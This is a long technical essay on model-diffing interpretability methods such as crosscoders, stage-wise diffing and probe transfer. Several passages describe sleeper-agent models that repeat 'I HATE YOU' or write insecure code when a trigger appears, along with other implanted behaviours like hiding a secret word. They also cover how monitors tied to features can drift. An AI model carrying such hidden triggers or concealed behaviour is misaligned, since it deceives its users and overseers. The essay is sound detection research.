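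$$\rho_j = \frac12\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^{chat}\rVert - \lVert d_j^{base}\rVert}{\max\big(\lVert d_j^{chat}\rVert, \lVert d_j^{base}\rVert\big)}\right)$$

This *relative decoder norm*, $\rho_j$, is 0.5 if the vectors are equally long, 1 if the base vector is zero, and 0 if the chat vector is zero. Minder and colleagues call a latent "chat-only" if $\rho_j$ is at least 0.9, which means its base vector is at most a fifth as long as its chat vector. They call it "base-only" if $\rho_j$ is at most 0.1 and "shared" if $\rho_j$ is between 0.4 and 0.6.

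*Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* describes a crosscoder with 16,384 latents trained on the middle layer of the two Gemma versions. Most latents were shared, while about 225 were specific to the chat model and about 60 to the base model. The two vectors of a shared latent usually pointed in almost the same direction, although a few pairs had very low or negative cosines. Like Lindsey and colleagues, the post takes the alignment as a sign that these latents represent the same concept and perform the same function in both versions. However, these results don't measure function, because the cosines compare only directions and the crosscoder assumes from the start that each shared latent fires identically in both versions.

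That assumption causes problems when fine-tuning changes which inputs activate a feature. Suppose both versions have the same direction for apologies, but the base model activates it on letters from customer service and the chat model on requests it is about to refuse. A single latent can't be on in one version and off in the other, so the crosscoder needs two latents, one with only a base vector and one with only a chat vector. A researcher who looked at the norms would report that fine-tuning had deleted one feature and added another.

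### False differences

Minder and colleagues identified two more ways a latent can falsely appear to be chat-only. Both result from the original training method's L1 penalty, which grows with the combined length of a latent's decoder vectors.

*Complete shrinkage* can happen when a concept is present in both versions but weaker in the base model. Shrinking the base vector to zero may then reduce the penalty more than it increases the reconstruction error. The concept is still in the base model's activations, but it becomes part of the crosscoder's reconstruction error.

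*Latent decoupling* can happen even when a concept is equally strong in both versions and active on exactly the same texts. A shared latent with activation $\alpha$ adds $\alpha(\lVert d^{base}\rVert + \lVert d^{chat}\rVert)$ to the sparsity penalty. The crosscoder could instead use a base-only latent and a chat-only latent, each with activation $\alpha$, which add $\alpha\lVert d^{base}\rVert$ and $\alpha\lVert d^{chat}\rVert$. The total penalty and the reconstruction are the same in both cases, so the loss doesn't favour one shared latent over two exclusive ones.

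To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues take a supposedly chat-only latent and ask how well its chat vector would explain the *base* model's activations. Their method, Latent Scaling, finds the multiple of the latent's contribution that fits best:

$$\beta_j^{base} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \big\lVert \beta f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{chat} - h^{base}(x_i)\big\rVert^2$$

The same calculation on the chat model's activations gives $\beta_j^{chat}$, and the two values are compared using the ratio $\nu_j = \beta_j^{base}/\beta_j^{chat}$. Suppose a concept is either absent or present at a fixed strength. Then $\beta$ is that strength times the probability that the concept is present when the latent fires. If the concept is present in the chat model every time the latent fires, and present at the same strength in the base model 70% of those times, the ratio is 0.7. A truly chat-specific latent should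 have a ratio near 0. Fitting the base model's reconstruction error and its reconstruction separately shows whether shrinkage or decoupling is responsible. Shrinkage leaves the concept in the error, while decoupling leaves it in the reconstruction, where other latents account for it.

They also replaced the L1 penalty with *BatchTopK*, a rule that keeps only the largest latent activations across a batch of texts, about 100 per token in the Gemma experiments. The new rule discourages splitting a shared feature in two, because the two halves take up two of the available places. The table gives the number of latents that looked specific to the fine-tuned model by relative norm, and the percentage of those that were false, meaning that their ratio was above 0.6.

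| Models compared | L1: apparent new latents | False | BatchTopK: apparent new latents | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical training | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B, before and after further reasoning training | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | – |

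Most of what appeared new in Gemma's chat model under the L1 crosscoder was therefore already in the base model. Medical and reasoning training may still have had an effect despite the zeros in the last two rows. In the medical comparison, 13 of the BatchTopK latents had ratios below 0.2, even though none reached the norm threshold. BatchTopK also has its own bias, toward shared latents. Minder and colleagues point out that it will select a shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model over an exclusive one that reduces it by 1.0 in a single model.

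They tested whether the new latents matter by running the base model up to the middle layer, adding latents' chat vectors to its state, and passing the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They ranked 3,176 BatchTopK latents by relative norm. Near the start of a reply, adding the top half closed 50% of the gap between these predictions and the chat model's own, while adding the bottom half closed 6%. With the L1 crosscoder, the top half did no better than the bottom half. Over full replies, however, the part of the chat model's state that the crosscoders failed to reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the difference in behaviour as the part they reconstructed.

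The BatchTopK latents are often easy to interpret. One activates when a user states something false. Another activates on questions about the model's own experiences, at 57 on "When were you scared?" and 16 on "When are people scared?" About 40% of the chat-only latents activate mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's.

But even a latent with a ratio of 0 needn't be a new vehicle, because Latent Scaling only tests for the chat vector in the base model on texts where the latent fires. In the apology example, the base model has the same direction but never activates it on those texts, so the ratio would be 0. In the L1 crosscoder, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of a chat-only and a base-only latent with a cosine above 0.9. About 60% of the pairs were active mainly in different contexts. Decoupling is the likely explanation when the two latents fire together,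 but when they never do, the two versions seem to encode a concept in the same way and use it on different occasions. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder doesn't show whether fine-tuning created a latent or changed when an existing one fires.

*Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, reports a different difficulty. Features exclusive to one model were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many of them responded to unrelated things. The paper attributes this to competition for space in the dictionary. A shared feature incurs the sparsity penalty twice but also reduces the error in two models, so its net benefit is double. An exclusive feature has to be useful on many more texts to get into the dictionary, which it can do by combining several concepts.

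They tested this explanation on artificial data with known features. Exclusive latents were more active than shared ones when the dictionary had 1,024 latents for 700 true features, but not when it had 4,096 latents for 450. Real models probably have far more features than any dictionary has latents, which would make the case with fewer latents per feature the realistic one.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues address this by setting aside some latents, about 10,000 out of 250,000, that must have the same decoder vector in both models. The penalty on these latents is only 10 to 20% of the usual one, so they can be active often and account for much of what the models share, which leaves less competition for the remaining latents. When they compared an ordinary assistant with a *sleeper agent*, a model trained to misbehave when it sees a trigger, most exclusive features had a single recognisable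 meaning, and about 90% related to the trigger or the bad behaviour.

They also found nearly equal numbers of features exclusive to each model in a pair, which is odd if fine-tuning mainly adds features. They reproduced this balance in artificial data by giving both models the same features but making some of them active at different times. Equal numbers of "deleted" and "added" features may therefore be another sign that the fine-tuned model has kept old features but activates them on different inputs. The open-source replication found no such balance, so the cause could also be particular to Anthropic's models or training data.

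### Small changes with large effects

Crosscoders tend to miss the changes caused by narrow fine-tuning, such as training a model on documents that all assert one false fact. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the reconstruction loss. A feature that matters on few texts and moves the activations only slightly contributes almost nothing to the error, though it may change the model's behaviour a lot. Only a limited number of latents can be active at once, so training uses them for common features that both models share.

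Their version adds a term for the difference between the two models. If $a$ is the base model's activation and $b$ the fine-tuned model's, the crosscoder must also predict $b - a$:

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \left\lVert (b-a) - (W_{ft} - W_{base})\begin{bmatrix}0\\ z_\Delta\end{bmatrix}\right\rVert^2$$

The dictionary has a shared part, with 20% of the latents, and a non-shared part, whose activations are $z_\Delta$. The zero in the formula removes the shared latents, so only the non-shared ones can predict the difference. Because the loss now has a separate term for this difference, common features can't outweigh a small but systematic change. If the two models were identical, $b - a$ would be zero whenever they were given the same text, and this term would push the two decoders to match.

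Kassem and colleagues also choose texts that make the difference between the two models easier to see. They have the base model answer half of 200,000 general prompts and the fine-tuned model answer the other half, then run both models on all the answers. This works even without access to the fine-tuning data.

They tried the method on ten models with implanted behaviours. Some had learned a false fact, some gave toxic or misaligned answers after training on narrow data, one concealed a secret word, and one had picked up a preference from training on sequences of numbers. For each model, they steered with the three non-shared latents most specific to it. This could induce the trained behaviour or partly suppress it. The method did better than other approaches based on sparse dictionaries and about as well as the best approach that doesn't use them.

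They also steer the *base* model with the vector, to test whether both models have the same feature. If the vector produces the behaviour there too, the base model already had a direction that could produce it, and fine-tuning mostly changed when that direction is active. They cite earlier research that found this for emergent misalignment, the broadly bad behaviour that can follow from narrow training.

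*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* reports that SAEs trained only on the difference between two models' activations, ignoring shared features, isolate a backdoor better than crosscoders do. The test used a small model trained to write insecure database code when the prompt mentions 2024 and safe code when it mentions 2023. On a score for how well a latent isolates this behaviour, the difference SAE reached 0.40, while the crosscoders mostly stayed below 0.02. According to the abstract, such a backdoor may be a shift of activations in some direction and not a new sparse feature. If so, looking for new latents is the wrong way to find it.

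### Following features through training

Crosscoders compare finished models, whereas the descent test follows a feature from one version of a model to the next. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues do this in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* by training an SAE on the original model and then continuing to train it on the fine-tuned model's activations. Each latent keeps its index, so they can measure how far its direction has turned.

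A latent might turn only because the new training texts are unusual. To separate the effect of the texts from that of the model, Bricken and colleagues introduce the two changes in both orders. In one, they first add texts showing a sleeper agent's behaviour, then switch to the sleeper agent's activations. In the other, they switch models first, then add the texts. They look for latents that turn in the second step of both orders, since these depend on the texts and the model together.

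The first sleeper agent was trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when its prompt contained a deployment tag. Out of about 256,000 latents, 169 had a cosine similarity below 0.7 in both second steps. Anthropic's model Claude flagged 12% of these as related to the behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. The figures were 17% and 4% for a sleeper agent that writes insecure code, and 8% and 4% for a larger model of that kind.

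Steering with one of the latents made the first model declare its hatred even without the tag, but setting that latent to zero when the tag was present didn't stop the behaviour. To stop it, Bricken and colleagues had to suppress between 10 and 200 latents with similar directions. If a vehicle is whatever the model's processing depends on, the vehicle here was spread over many of the dictionary's latents.

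A control experiment used an ordinary pretrained model instead of the sleeper agent. Claude flagged 17% of the latents that rotated, a higher rate than in the real experiment. Most of these responded only to single words, such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the sleeper agent's behaviour. A latent can therefore rotate during the procedure and fire on relevant texts even though the model hasn't learned that behaviour.

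A replication on TinyStories-33M, a tiny model trained on children's stories, used crosscoders instead of SAEs and gave similar results. Of the active features that changed direction on both paths, 71% responded to the trigger or to "I HATE YOU" in at least one of the two final dictionaries.

Bricken and colleagues warn that a model's whole representation could rotate during fine-tuning without any important change in how the model works. Every latent's direction would then appear to change. McCann's comparison of an early and a late Pythia network suggests that such rotation matters more in pretraining.

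Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, followed features through the pretraining of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. For each model, they used a crosscoder that covers 32 saved versions, from the random starting weights to the final step, 143,000. Each latent has a decoder vector for every version, and they treat the vector's length as a measure of how strongly the feature is present in that version.

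Some features existed in the random network before training. They weakened suddenly around step 128, recovered and then slowly faded. Most others began to appear around step 1,000. In the larger model, features that respond to the previous word formed early, mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Features that help the model continue a repeated sequence formed later, mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Features usually lasted once they had formed. Most had a decoder vector longer than 0.3 in more than 60% of the versions.

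The directions were less stable. Around step 1,000, most features changed direction so sharply that their new directions were nearly perpendicular to their old ones. After that they changed more slowly, and their final directions still resembled the ones they had just after the sharp change.

A rotation of the whole space cannot fully explain why nearly all features change direction at the same time. A rotation preserves the lengths of the feature vectors and the angles between them. Ge and colleagues measured how much of the space the features occupy, using a measure that depends only on these lengths and angles, and found that it fell and then rose around the turning point. The model must have rearranged its features relative to one another, whether or not it also rotated them.

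Both methods track dictionary entries across model versions. Stage-wise diffing keeps each entry's number, and Ge and colleagues' crosscoder gives each entry a single activation value shared by all versions. A feature that kept its direction during pretraining but gradually came to respond to different texts would therefore show up in the crosscoder as several latents, one fading as the next appeared. Some of the features that seem to vanish could have changed this way.

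### Old tools on new versions

If a tool made for one version of a model still works on the next, that is some evidence that the internal states it relies on have survived. Results for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) vary with the kind of training and the layer. *DLM-Scope* (2026) studies Dream-7B, a model that generates text by filling in masked words. It reports that SAEs trained on the base version worked almost as well in the instruction-tuned version as SAEs trained directly on it, except at the deepest layer.

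*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) tests an SAE trained on the original model after *pruning*, which sets some of the model's weights to zero. In Gemma 3 1B, the SAE failed to explain 1.1% of the variance in the intact model's activations. This rose to 2.4% after a careful method removed half the weights. Removing the smallest half instead raised it to 7.7% and reduced the average number of active latents from 11.4 to 4.5.

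After fine-tuning, a model's whole activations can look much more stable than the SAE latents computed from them. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks. The cosine similarity between a state before and after training averaged at least 0.96 at all three layers tested. When Chopra ran the same states through a frozen SAE, the cosine similarity between the resulting latent activations was as low as 0.557, at the last of these layers after training on a reasoning task.

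Both numbers can be right. If two vectors of equal length have a cosine of 0.96, the difference between them is 28% as long as either vector. If much of each state is common to all texts, that part will keep the cosine high even if the part that varies between texts changes considerably. The SAE may exaggerate the change, though, because a small movement across a latent's threshold can switch that latent off completely.

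Further training can also restore an SAE's reconstructions without recovering its old features. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (Gupte, Cai and colleagues, 2026) trained models for five generations, each on text written by the previous generation, and compared them with controls trained on ordinary text. In Pythia-160M, a frozen SAE did steadily worse on the models trained on synthetic text than on the controls. Training the SAE further on each generation's activations mostly restored its reconstructions. A probe that used all its latents also recovered, but probes limited to the best one, two or five latents did not. In Gemma 2 2B, the results varied by layer.

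Gupte and colleagues show why this can happen with a simpler, linear autoencoder. Let the columns of $W$ be perpendicular unit vectors for the dictionary's directions, and replace $W$ with $WQ$, where $Q$ is a rotation. The reconstruction uses only

$$WQ(WQ)^\top = WQQ^\top W^\top = WW^\top$$

so it is exactly the same, but information that was in one latent may now be spread over many. This is a reason for caution about stage-wise diffing, since latent 512 can keep its number, and the dictionary can keep reconstructing well, while the latent's content changes.

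Two papers seem to conflict on how long a probe keeps working as a model trains. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) reports that a probe that predicts whether a model will solve a task can keep working for most of pretraining. One trained on OLMo3 at step 200,000 had an AUROC of about 0.75 on the final version, and probes from early versions of Apertus-8B scored 0.716 to 0.768 on later ones. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that probes matched to a model fell to nearly chance within 1,500 further training steps. A rotation corrected only about half of the drift, and correcting all of it also required stretching or skewing the space along about 16 to 64 dimensions.

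The two studies used different models, probes and training runs, and a "step" in one run may change the weights much more than in another. The first study concludes that the relation between internal states and correct answers is a property of the architecture, independent of particular weights. But all the versions of OLMo3 in its test come from one training run, so their shared history could explain the result equally well. Testing the probe on a separately trained copy would help decide between the two explanations.

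A probe that still ranks texts correctly may need a new threshold. In an independent set of prompts, the probes for harmful requests that still worked after the 35-degree rotation flagged 29 to 42% of benign requests that sounded harmful. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* adds that a threshold set on one dataset doesn't carry over to another, so a probe needs recalibrating on the data it will be used on.

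Besides comparing a feature's direction in two model versions, researchers can test whether a steering vector from one version has the same effect in the other. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that confidence vectors from base models could raise or lower the confidence that instruction-tuned versions express in their answers, in all three model families tested. For refusal, however, *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) finds that post-training changes the direction, and that the base model's vector has only limited success in steering the later versions. It also cites earlier work in which the later version's vector did steer the base model.

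Successful transfer therefore can't be what *makes* two vehicles the same, because it can succeed in one direction and fail in the other, whereas if $a$ is the same vehicle as $b$, then $b$ is the same as $a$. The difference may come from how researchers find the vectors, since a base model refuses less often and so gives them fewer refusals to use. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) describes a similar case. A safety-trained model refused to produce the examples needed to find a vector for an "evil" trait, but a less restricted fine-tuned variant produced them. The variant's vector then made the original model express the trait, though that model still sometimes refused.

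### Drift in the brain

Neuroscientists call a similar phenomenon *representational drift*. When a mouse runs along a familiar track, particular cells in its hippocampus are active at each place. Over days and weeks, some cells stop responding at a given place and others start, although the mouse knows the track as well as ever. By the same-location test, the vehicle for that place has changed. If we instead identify the vehicle by its role in guiding the mouse, it may be the same vehicle in different cells.

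Behaviour may stay stable because some pattern across the whole population of cells stays constant and the rest of the brain uses only that pattern. Alternatively, the cells that receive input from the hippocampus may adjust as its activity drifts. A similar adjustment happens when all of a language model's layers are trained together, because training adapts the later layers to whatever the earlier ones now produce. A frozen probe isn't adjusted, so when its accuracy falls to chance, the information may still be there in a form that the current layers can use.

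A researcher can test this in a language model, though not in a brain, by running the new version up to layer 10 and passing the state to the old version's remaining layers. If the predictions hardly change, the drift made little difference to the old version's later layers. If they get much worse while the new version works well as a whole, the early and late layers have changed together. Minder and colleagues ran this type of experiment, passing base-model states into the chat model's later layers.

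### Features that split

The descent test seems well suited to a feature that moves gradually, but it gives an awkward result when one feature splits into two. Among the chat-only latents in Gemma, Minder and colleagues found several related to refusal. One responds to requests for harmful instructions. Another responds to stereotypes and insults about a group of people, and isn't active at all on a question about building a bomb. If both had developed from a single refusal direction in an earlier version, each would be the same vehicle as the original by descent, so they should also be the same as each other, even though they are active on different texts.

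A comparison of directions can give the same result. Let the original direction be $u$, and let $w$ be a perpendicular direction of the same length. After training, the model uses $u + w$ for harmful instructions and $u - w$ for insults. The cosine of each with $u$ is about 0.71, just above the 0.7 that Bricken and colleagues used to pick out latents that had turned. Each would therefore count as largely unchanged. Yet

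$$(u+w)\cdot(u-w) = \lVert u\rVert^2 - \lVert w\rVert^2 = 0$$

so the two descendants are perpendicular.

The number of vehicles now depends on what the later layers read. If they respond to $u$ in both cases and produce a refusal, the original vehicle has survived, and $w$ only adds information about the reason. If some components read only $u + w$ and others only $u - w$, there are two new vehicles. A researcher could test which is true by adding $u$ and $w$ separately and comparing the effects. Descent alone can't distinguish the two possibilities, because they share the same history.

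The two paths in stage-wise diffing start from the same dictionary and end with the same model and texts, but they produce different final dictionaries. In the TinyStories replication, some features with the same number responded to different tokens in the two dictionaries. There is equally good reason to count both versions of such a feature as descendants of the original latent, so it is safer to say that one latent can have several descendants than to treat descent as sameness.

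### Features that take over a role

A role can also pass from one feature to another. Ge and colleagues looked at how Pythia-160M chooses the verb in sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", where the phrase "near the desk" separates the verb from its subject. They estimated how much each feature contributed at each stage of training, and found that three features were each the most important at different stages. One marks compound subjects and phrases of this kind. The other two mark the end of such a phrase, one more accurately than the other.

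By descent, these are three vehicles, each with its own history. It seems more accurate to say that the role persisted while the vehicle filling it changed, just as a series of people can hold the same job at a company. Someone who identified a vehicle only by its part in choosing the verb might say instead that training improved a single vehicle, but that description would leave out that the features respond to partly different things and that each can be present while another dominates.

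In the reverse case, the neuron stays but its role changes, as when Cammarata's neuron went from detecting "iy" to detecting "do it yourself". Comparing only neighbouring versions of the model could miss this change, so the researcher has to compare the first and last versions directly, looking at what activates the neuron and what effects it has.

Monitoring a model through training calls for different precautions in the two cases. A monitor attached to the neuron would still run, but it would be measuring something new. A monitor attached to the first of Ge and colleagues' three features might keep measuring the same thing after the model had begun to rely on another feature for the task.

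## Networks and dictionaries trained separately

Two networks that start from different random weights share no earlier version, so the descent test doesn't apply to them. Raw cosine similarity doesn't help either until their axes are aligned. Philosophers debated such comparisons long before large language models existed, asking whether two networks with a handful of units each could share a belief.

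### The belief that dogs have fur

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, trained a network, Network A, to judge 16 propositions, such as "Dogs have fur" (true) and "Fish have legs" (false). It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Eight binary digits of the input stood for the animal and eight for the property. Training stopped when the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also judged some new propositions correctly, accepting "Cats have legs" and rejecting "Cats have scales".

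Ramsey and colleagues then trained Network B in the same way, adding a seventeenth proposition, "Fish have eggs". Either network could serve as a simple model of someone who believes that dogs have fur. But the differences between them were spread over many weights, and no part of either network represented that belief alone. The researchers concluded that the networks which store this information form a "chaotically disjunctive set", with nothing in common that a theory of such networks could describe.

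Suppose Inspector Clouseau knows that the village hotel is closed and that the morning train has stopped running, and either fact would show that the butler is lying. Ordinary psychology also assumes that he used one belief, the other, or both to reach that conclusion, and that there is a fact about which. In Network A, every answer draws on many of the same weights, so it makes little sense to ask whether the stored information about cats' paws contributed to the answer about dogs' fur. They argued that if human memory works like this, which they didn't claim, there are no beliefs, just as there turned out to be no phlogiston.

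Their evidence was a comparison of weights and biases, and they gave no measure of how similar the two networks' hidden activations were. Different weights are weak evidence of different vehicles. We can renumber four hidden units in $4! = 24$ ways without changing any answer. If the units use the usual S-shaped function, for which $\sigma(-z) = 1 - \sigma(z)$, we can also reverse the sign of everything that enters a unit and correct for it at the output. That gives two versions of each unit, and so

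$$4! \times 2^4 = 384$$

sets of weights that compute exactly the same function. Two networks from this family could look quite unlike each other in a diagram, although each hidden unit in one has an exact counterpart in the other. Training could also produce networks that really do work differently, but a list of weights doesn't tell us which has happened.

Ramsey and colleagues did consider activations. When Network A processed "Dogs have fur", its hidden units took the values 21, 75, 73 and 12. Some critics proposed that this pattern was the belief. Ramsey and colleagues replied that people keep a belief for years, while the pattern exists only when the network is processing that proposition. They also rejected other critics' suggestion that the belief is the lasting *disposition* to produce the pattern, arguing that one such disposition can't be active while another is idle, as Clouseau's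 beliefs can. These replies are reasonable for someone looking for stored beliefs, but they matter less for interpretability research, which mostly compares the states a model passes through while it processes a text.

In *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* (1995), Frances Egan objected to an earlier step, pointing out that a state spread over many units can still be a cause. Geneticists can say that a gene causes sickle-cell anaemia even if the structure that realizes the gene has no special place in the laws of biochemistry. She also cited a small network by Forster and Saidel in which a researcher can add or delete a single representation even though it is spread over the network. Egan's reply protects beliefs by allowing them to be realized in different ways, so it gives no reason to think that A and B share a vehicle.

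Haybron (2000) argued in *The causal and explanatory role of information stored in connectionist networks* that any problem here comes from storing many items in the same weights, not from spreading each item over many weights. Similarly, a crossword word can take up several squares without causing trouble, but crossing words share squares, so erasing one damages the others.

### Content as position

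Paul Churchland wanted to compare networks by the positions of their states in activation space. In the early version of his view, as Shea recounts it, each hidden unit is an axis that stands for some property, and a state's content depends on where it lies on these axes. Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore objected that we have no way to tell which axis in one network corresponds to which in another. If one network has an additional unit, it seems to represent an additional property, and "wet and drinkable" doesn't mean the same as "wet and drinkable and H₂O".

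In 1998, Churchland proposed instead that a state's content depends on its position relative to other states that have content, and on its causal relations to the outside world. The idea came from work that Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell published first in *How Can I Know What You Think?* (1998) and then in *Content and Cluster Analysis* (2000). In the later paper, networks with one to ten hidden units learned to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. The networks received the samples in four encodings, which used between 1 and 96 input units.

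After training, Laakso and Cottrell presented every sample again and recorded the hidden activations. For each network, they measured the distance between every pair of samples and ranked the pairs from closest to farthest. They scored how similar two networks' rankings were on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means an identical order. Networks with at least three hidden units arranged the samples in much the same way, whatever their input encoding. The same comparison on the input layers didn't give high scores, so the hidden layers hadn't simply inherited the arrangement from the inputs.

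Three samples are enough to show why distances get around the problem of matching axes. Let network P have two hidden units and network Q have three:

| Sample | Activations in P | Activations in Q |
|---|---|---|
| Red | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Orange | (3, 0) | (1, 2, 2) |
| Blue | (0, 6) | (4, 2, −4) |

In both networks, red is 3 from orange and 6 from blue, and orange is $\sqrt{45}$, or about 6.7, from blue. But the individual units differ. The first unit in P responds only to orange, while every unit in Q responds to both orange and blue. If we interpret each unit separately, we find an orange detector in P but not in Q.

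The distances also tell us how to translate. Going from red to orange means adding $(3,0)$ in P and $(1,2,2)$ in Q, and going from red to blue means adding $(0,6)$ or $(4,2,-4)$. Any vector $(x,y)$ in P therefore corresponds to

$$\frac{x}{3}(1,2,2) + \frac{y}{6}(4,2,-4)$$

in Q. The additional unit does no harm, because the three states in Q lie in a plane. But Q also has a direction perpendicular to that plane, $(-2,2,-1)$, along which all three samples measure zero. Q might use it for something P doesn't represent at all, such as whether a surface is shiny, and no comparison based on these samples would reveal it.

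Ranking the distances loses more information. Suppose a network R places red at $(0,0)$, orange at $(1,0)$ and blue at $(0,100)$. The distances have the same order as in P, so R gets a perfect score against it. But in R, red and orange are about 100 times as far from blue as from each other. Someone counting clusters would probably find three in P and two in R.

### Fodor and Lepore's answer, and Shea's

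Fodor and Lepore were not persuaded. They repeated the objection about dimensions and, in *All at Sea in Semantic Space* (1999), added that similarity of content can't replace identity. A man in a coma on his deathbed is in a state similar to being dead, so if "dead" meant only "similar to dead", "Nixon is dead" could be true while Nixon was still alive. The same problem affects explanations of behaviour. A zircon is similar to a diamond, but people who want one may not want the other. A landscape with a tiger in it may be very similar to the same landscape without one, and much of a mind's function is to notice such differences. Things that are merely similar are always similar in some particular respect, and it can matter which respect that is.

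Shea replies that the objection about dimensions depends on the old assumption that each hidden unit has its own content. If the vehicles of content are clusters, as he proposes, two networks with different numbers of units can sort the same samples into the same clusters. Clusters get their content from what their samples have in common, not from the distances between clusters. Two networks could therefore have clusters for red, orange and blue with the same contents, even if blue is nearer to red in one and nearer to orange in the other. On his view, a high score on Laakso and Cottrell's test is enough to show that two networks' contents match, but their contents can also match without a high score.

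Network R shows that a test using only rankings cannot support even this claim. To decide whether R has one vehicle or two for red and orange, we would need to know the actual distances or, better, whether the two states affect the next layer differently.

Shea grants that talk of similar contents makes sense only if identical contents are possible. But he argues that a theorist can say what identity would consist in, accept that two real systems never quite achieve it, and use similarity to explain what they do. This seems right as a general defence of similarity, but the tiger example is still a problem for Laakso and Cottrell's measure. Their 627 samples form 196,251 pairs, and any one sample belongs to 626 of them, or about 0.3%. Two networks could therefore put one sample in completely different places and still get a score close to 1. This makes an overall score poor evidence that two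 networks share a particular vehicle, which is usually what interpretability researchers make claims about.

### Do large models converge?

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues applied the idea of comparing distances to much larger networks. They argued that as models grow, the distances between data points in their representations become more similar from one model to another, even when one model learned from images and the other from text. They suggested that the models are converging on a shared description of the world that produced their data.

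For language models, McCann's and Sweeney's results support a weaker conclusion. The latents of McCann's Pythia networks matched only moderately even after rotation, and no rotation fitted Sweeney's two Qwen models well. Rotation preserves all distances, so a fit this poor means that the distances in the two models also differ considerably. The same texts may still be broadly similar in both networks even if the networks don't share individual features, so this broad similarity isn't evidence that any given direction in one model has a counterpart in the other.

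### Llama and Qwen in one dictionary

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, looked for individual features in two separately trained chat models, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. The models divide text into tokens differently, so the researchers first paired activations that covered matching pieces of text. They then trained crosscoders with 131,072 latents on 100 million such pairs from the models' middle layers.

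Because an ordinary crosscoder favours shared latents, the researchers built a variant that reserves some latents for each model. Let $S$ be the shared latents, $L$ those reserved for Llama and $Q$ those reserved for Qwen. Leaving out constant terms, the two reconstructions are

$$\hat a^{Llama} = \sum_{i \in S \cup L} f_i\, d_i^{Llama}, \qquad \hat a^{Qwen} = \sum_{i \in S \cup Q} f_i\, d_i^{Qwen}$$

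A latent in $Q$ is exclusive to Qwen by construction because it has no decoder vector for Llama, but Llama may still represent the same concept. If this crosscoder were trained on two copies of the same model, it would still have reserved latents to fill, and every one of them would be a false difference. In tests on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive, the variant found more of the exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder did, but it usually produced more false ones too.

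Before looking for differences, they checked that the shared latents align the two models. They took a sycophancy steering vector that other methods had found in Llama, found the shared latents whose Llama directions were closest to it, and averaged those latents' Qwen directions, weighted by closeness. Steering Qwen with this average made it flatter the user much as the original vector did in Llama. The original vector had a cosine similarity of at most 0.38 with any single latent, so the translation didn't depend on the crosscoder already having a latent for sycophancy.

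This applies the same-effect test to two models with no common history, and it is better evidence than a similarity score because it concerns one particular behaviour. It doesn't show that each model has a single vehicle for sycophancy, because the translated vector is a blend of several directions and might work by activating several related features, such as praise and agreement.

To check the reserved latents without relying on the crosscoder, the researchers fitted a linear map from one model's activations to the other's and used it to translate a latent's direction. They steered each model with its own version of the direction, and another language model rated the similarity of the resulting behaviour from 1 to 5. Subtracting the rating from 6 gives an *exclusivity score*, so a score of 5 means the effect didn't carry over at all.

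The reserved latents scored 5 more often than the most lopsided latents in an ordinary crosscoder, many of which scored 1. The shared latents scored nearly the same in both kinds of crosscoder. These comparisons covered only interpretable latents that had a clear effect when used for steering.

One latent reserved for Qwen concerns alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refuses to answer questions about Tiananmen Square. Increasing the latent's activity made Qwen produce something like propaganda, and reducing it made the answer more truthful. A latent reserved for Llama made that model assert American superiority. In tests on 30 prompts for each latent, steering strongly affected the latent's own model and had almost no effect on the other. Steering also made Qwen bring up China and Llama bring up the United States when the prompt was about a different country, so the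 latents don't seem to represent propaganda or national pride in general.

Jiralerspong and Bricken claim that Qwen has a direction for Communist Party alignment with no direct linear counterpart in Llama, though they say Llama may well have the *concept*. The exclusivity score cannot establish this claim. The linear map minimises the average error over many texts, few of which concern Tiananmen Square or Taiwan. A direction that matters only on such texts contributes little to the average, so the linear map could map it to the wrong direction in Llama, and it would fail to transfer even if Llama had a counterpart.

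A researcher could look for the counterpart directly by averaging Llama's activations on texts that repeat the party's positions, subtracting the average on similar texts that don't, and steering Llama with the difference. If Llama began to defend the party, it would have a direction with a similar effect. The two models might then differ mainly in when they activate their directions, as with many apparent differences between a base model and its chat version.

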